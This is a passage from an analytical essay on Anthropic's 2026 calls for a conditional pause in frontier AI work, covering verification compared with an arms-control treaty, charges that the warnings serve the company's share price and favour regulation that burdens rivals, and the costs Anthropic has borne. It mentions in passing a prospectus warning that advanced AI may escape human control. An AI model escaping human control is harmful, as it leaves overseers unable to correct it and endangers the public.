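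The treaty is encouraging in that a secretive state let its main enemy's officials into military sites once both governments wanted the weapons gone. The negotiations took about six years but built on earlier arms control talks, which is presumably why Anthropic wrote that such regimes took "decades".

A pause would differ from the treaty first in what it forbids. The treaty banned an object, so a single missile in the wrong place was a violation. A pause would ban only one use of chips that remain legal, so inspectors who found 50,000 of them would learn little until they knew what the chips were computing.

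Missiles destroyed under the treaty also could not be used again, whereas chips would stay in their racks throughout a pause. Either country could resume training within hours if the pause broke down, so neither could relax in the way the treaty allowed.

The rewards for cheating differ as well. Both governments kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few dozen hidden missiles would have changed the balance of power very little. One hidden training run might change it a great deal if it produced a model that could speed up the development of its successors. A pause would also require companies to give up products they expect to sell, whereas the missiles earned no revenue.

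In 2014, long after the treaty's inspections had stopped, the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned missile. The treaty ended after the United States withdrew in 2019. Governments could tolerate years of delay when the violation was one more type of missile, but a country that hid an AI programme for even one year might train several new generations of models in that time.

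## Whether the calls serve Anthropic's own interests

Anthropic sells the technology it wants to slow down, and it was preparing to sell its own shares when it first asked for the option of a pause. Critics have made three accusations on these grounds, and often run them together:

- The warnings are advertising, because a model dangerous enough to need a pause must also be a powerful product.
- The rules Anthropic wants would burden its rivals more than itself.
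- The promise to pause if others do costs nothing, because the others won't.

Each could be true without the others. A company could sincerely fear its own models and still draft a law that suits it.

### The listing and the share price

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent US regulators a draft registration statement, an early formal step towards selling shares to the public. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company had finished raising $65 billion from private investors a week earlier, at a valuation of $965 billion. Favaro and Clark's report came out three days after the filing.

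Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) put the company's value at $1.3 trillion, while *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) put it at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $119.5 billion in total, and the shares fell more than 10% on their second day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). By 24 November they were below $83. Tangermann also reported that the seven founders had filed to sell shares worth $1.96 billion, including about $280 million of Amodei's. Amodei therefore had a large personal interest in the share price when he published his essay on 30 November.

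The price rose that day. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that it was up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gave a closing price of $102.32, but the site published it more than two hours before the market closed, so it was probably a midday price.

The gain did not last. By Thursday 3 December the shares had fallen to about $82.79, below their price before the essay. That figure follows from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), which reported that they rose 10.98% on Friday to close at $91.88. On Monday 7 December, the first trading day after Amodei backed a conditional global pause, they fell by more than 7%. Al Bayan's *«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a Reuters report in Arabic, attributed the fall partly to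 his statements and partly to wider pressure on AI shares.

At most, these movements suggest that investors did not expect the November plan to cost Anthropic much. AI shares were swinging so widely that nobody can separate the effect of one essay from the effects of everything else.

### The warning in the prospectus

According to the summary of Segalla's September article in Veja, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI systems may escape human control and cause catastrophic harm. A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares.

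US law requires a company to describe the main risks of an investment, and buyers can sue if a prospectus omits or misstates something important. Companies therefore tend to list every serious danger they can think of. Anthropic also had a reason of its own to include this one. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, had said in September that AI could kill all humans and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, though he considered the risk from current models low (quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out that a prospectus that played down the danger would have contradicted him.

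Careful lawyers would have included the warning even if Amodei thought the danger was remote, so it is weak evidence both that the danger is large and that the warning is marketing.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Bloomberg wrote that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as "so good that they're bad". Before the June report, Altman had called its approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to exaggerating a risk and then selling the remedy. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, called the June report a "bait and switch", because most of its evidence concerned programming tools that people still supervised.

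The charge would have support if Anthropic's warnings exaggerated what outsiders measure, if Anthropic stopped making them once they started to hurt sales, or if its executives said something different in private. The timing of the June report fits the charge but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic was close to some financial milestone for most of 2026.

The Fudan researchers argued more convincingly that the figures in the report work equally well as a sales pitch. An investor who reads that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code learns that the product is good. The company has also used its warnings in advertising. During the football World Cup it ran a television commercial that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones, according to ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from the technology site The Information.

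The same article contains some of the best evidence on the other side. Earlier in the year, a director had proposed a cheerful campaign about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this technology raised more existential questions. Some investors complained that he did not listen to experienced advisers, and the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta criticised him, in part for being too gloomy. The director's proposal suggests that alarming the public was not obviously good for business.

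The June report also did not exaggerate in the way the charge implies. Favaro and Clark called their own most impressive productivity figure an overstatement, and METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. The warnings do help sell Claude, but there is little evidence that Anthropic makes them for that reason.

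### Whether the rules would burden rivals more

Economists speak of *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Anthropic's critics mostly use the term for an earlier step, when a company asks for rules that keep smaller rivals out.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chair of his science and technology council, has pressed this charge hardest. According to the Fudan researchers, he objected in June that Anthropic compared frontier AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and so was asking the government to protect its position. He thought the real aim was to suppress cheaper open-source models. The White House did not support the June proposal. Two days before the report appeared, it had issued an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation with AI companies.

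Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

A fixed compliance cost would be a heavier burden on smaller companies than on Anthropic. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $60 billion. An audit costing, say, $60 million would take about 0.1% of that, but 60% of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million a year.

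But the law Amodei outlined would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which leaves out most makers of small custom models. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to comply, but the audit would cost little compared with what it was already spending on chips. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the best new model, because its researchers would lose the most by not using it. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates worry about small models too. If Congress widened the law to cover them, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

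Critics in the press have made related arguments. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, wrote that Anthropic needs AI to keep its "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf thought Amodei was genuinely concerned but consistently asked for the kind of regulation that gives his company an advantage.

The best evidence for regulatory capture is Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways than a rival bill and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. About six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should stay open to lawsuits. Neither of these positions protects an established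 company. Amodei may have changed his mind under criticism, or the company may ask for less in private drafts than he does in public. The text of any bill Anthropic eventually supports will be better evidence than the leaked draft or Amodei's statement.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, "even at a cost". OpenAI and Google would probably not have done so if they thought the rules would let Anthropic take over the market. But their support doesn't rebut Sacks's version of the charge, because the four companies could share an interest in keeping out other competitors.

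If Anthropic was hoping to capture its regulator, it had made little progress by December. In October, Curi wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

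### Whether the promise is free

The Fudan researchers complained that Anthropic had offered only "a vague willingness to participate" in a pause while urging others to stop. The Internet Governance Project (2026) explained why nobody was likely to test that willingness. Its members had once tried to set up a neutral international body to determine who was behind cyberattacks. They learned that getting rival states to commit to such a body is much harder than knowing what to build.

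The expected cost of a conditional promise is the cost of keeping it multiplied by the chance of having to. If a pause would cost Anthropic $20 billion and the chance of a verified global agreement is 2%, the expected cost is $400 million. The real figure is probably lower, since a company loses less by stopping when its rivals stop too. In December, Amodei called the chances of a global pause "very low". The charge is therefore largely right about what the promise costs.

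A conditional promise can still be sincere. Governments offer to disarm if others do, and many of them mean it. A better test of sincerity is whether Anthropic works to bring about the condition. Its record is mixed. It is paying to develop outside evaluation, which a verified pause would need, but it has published nothing from the meetings it promised in June.

Anthropic's record also gives reason to doubt that it will keep promises that conflict with its interests. It had a binding commitment to halt development if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but replaced it with non-binding plans earlier in 2026. Karpf expected the same to happen to the September proposals, which he called "subject to revision" whenever they hindered Anthropic.

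In September, Sacks told the AI companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted product liability to discipline them instead of a system of government approval. He also doubted the danger, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". His advice to slow down is harder to dismiss than his diagnosis, because a company that believes its own warnings can act on some of them alone.

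Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did delay its own listing in 2026. Huxiu reported that Altman thought it unwise to list while safety work was unfinished, though OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. The same article cited people familiar with the matter who made the opposite argument, that a public company has to disclose more and faces closer outside scrutiny.

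### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei's main reply is that the company has paid for its principles. He wrote in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and capture, and in November that it had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He had supplied details on 21 October, in a post on X replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that the post listed nine costly decisions. The clearest costs, from that list and elsewhere, are these:

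| Decision | What it cost | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Mythos-class models off general sale from February to June | By Amodei's estimate, a "significant chunk" of a lead of several months | Selected partners had access, and the secrecy attracted publicity |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons | A $200 million contract, and other government business | The dispute was about military use and not about the pace of AI |
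| Delaying the next model's training | At least six weeks | Other research continued |

The $200 million is about 0.3% of $60 billion, but the dispute cost Anthropic more than the contract. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic argued in court would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had an obvious reason to give the court a high figure, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

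These are real losses, and a company that cared only about money would probably have avoided some of them. Anthropic also survived them easily. By Huxiu's figures, its annualised revenue grew more than sixfold between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

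None of this shows that Anthropic would accept a long pause, which would cost it much more. Amodei has not asked it to. In his September essay, he presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

### What a speaker's interest can show

A company's warnings can be true even if it benefits from people believing them. Tham (2026) took this view of the June report in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, published in The Straits Times. She called Anthropic an "unreliable messenger" and repeated the charges of hypocrisy and self-promotion, but concluded that its concerns were valid.

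Interest does affect how much a warning should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. If it is real, the company will warn about it 90% of the time. Because warnings also bring publicity, the company would warn 60% of the time even if the danger were not real. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the warning should raise the reader's estimate to

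(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

An evaluator with nothing to gain might give a false warning only 10% of the time, and its warning would raise the estimate to about 69%. The company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence, but is no reason to think the danger *less* likely than before.

Some critics have commercial interests too. Altman competes with Anthropic, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Others who aren't promoting a company's shares, such as Lifland's group, think Amodei asks for too little in his plan.

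How much a speaker's interest matters also depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can examine the argument for a 60-day waiting period, or read a draft bill and work out who would pay for it, without trusting Amodei. But outsiders can't check his statements about how fast Anthropic's research is moving, or how its unreleased models behave, without access. Independent evidence is most useful for these claims, and the nearest thing to it is the October review in which METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the risk but found the company's own evidence insufficient.
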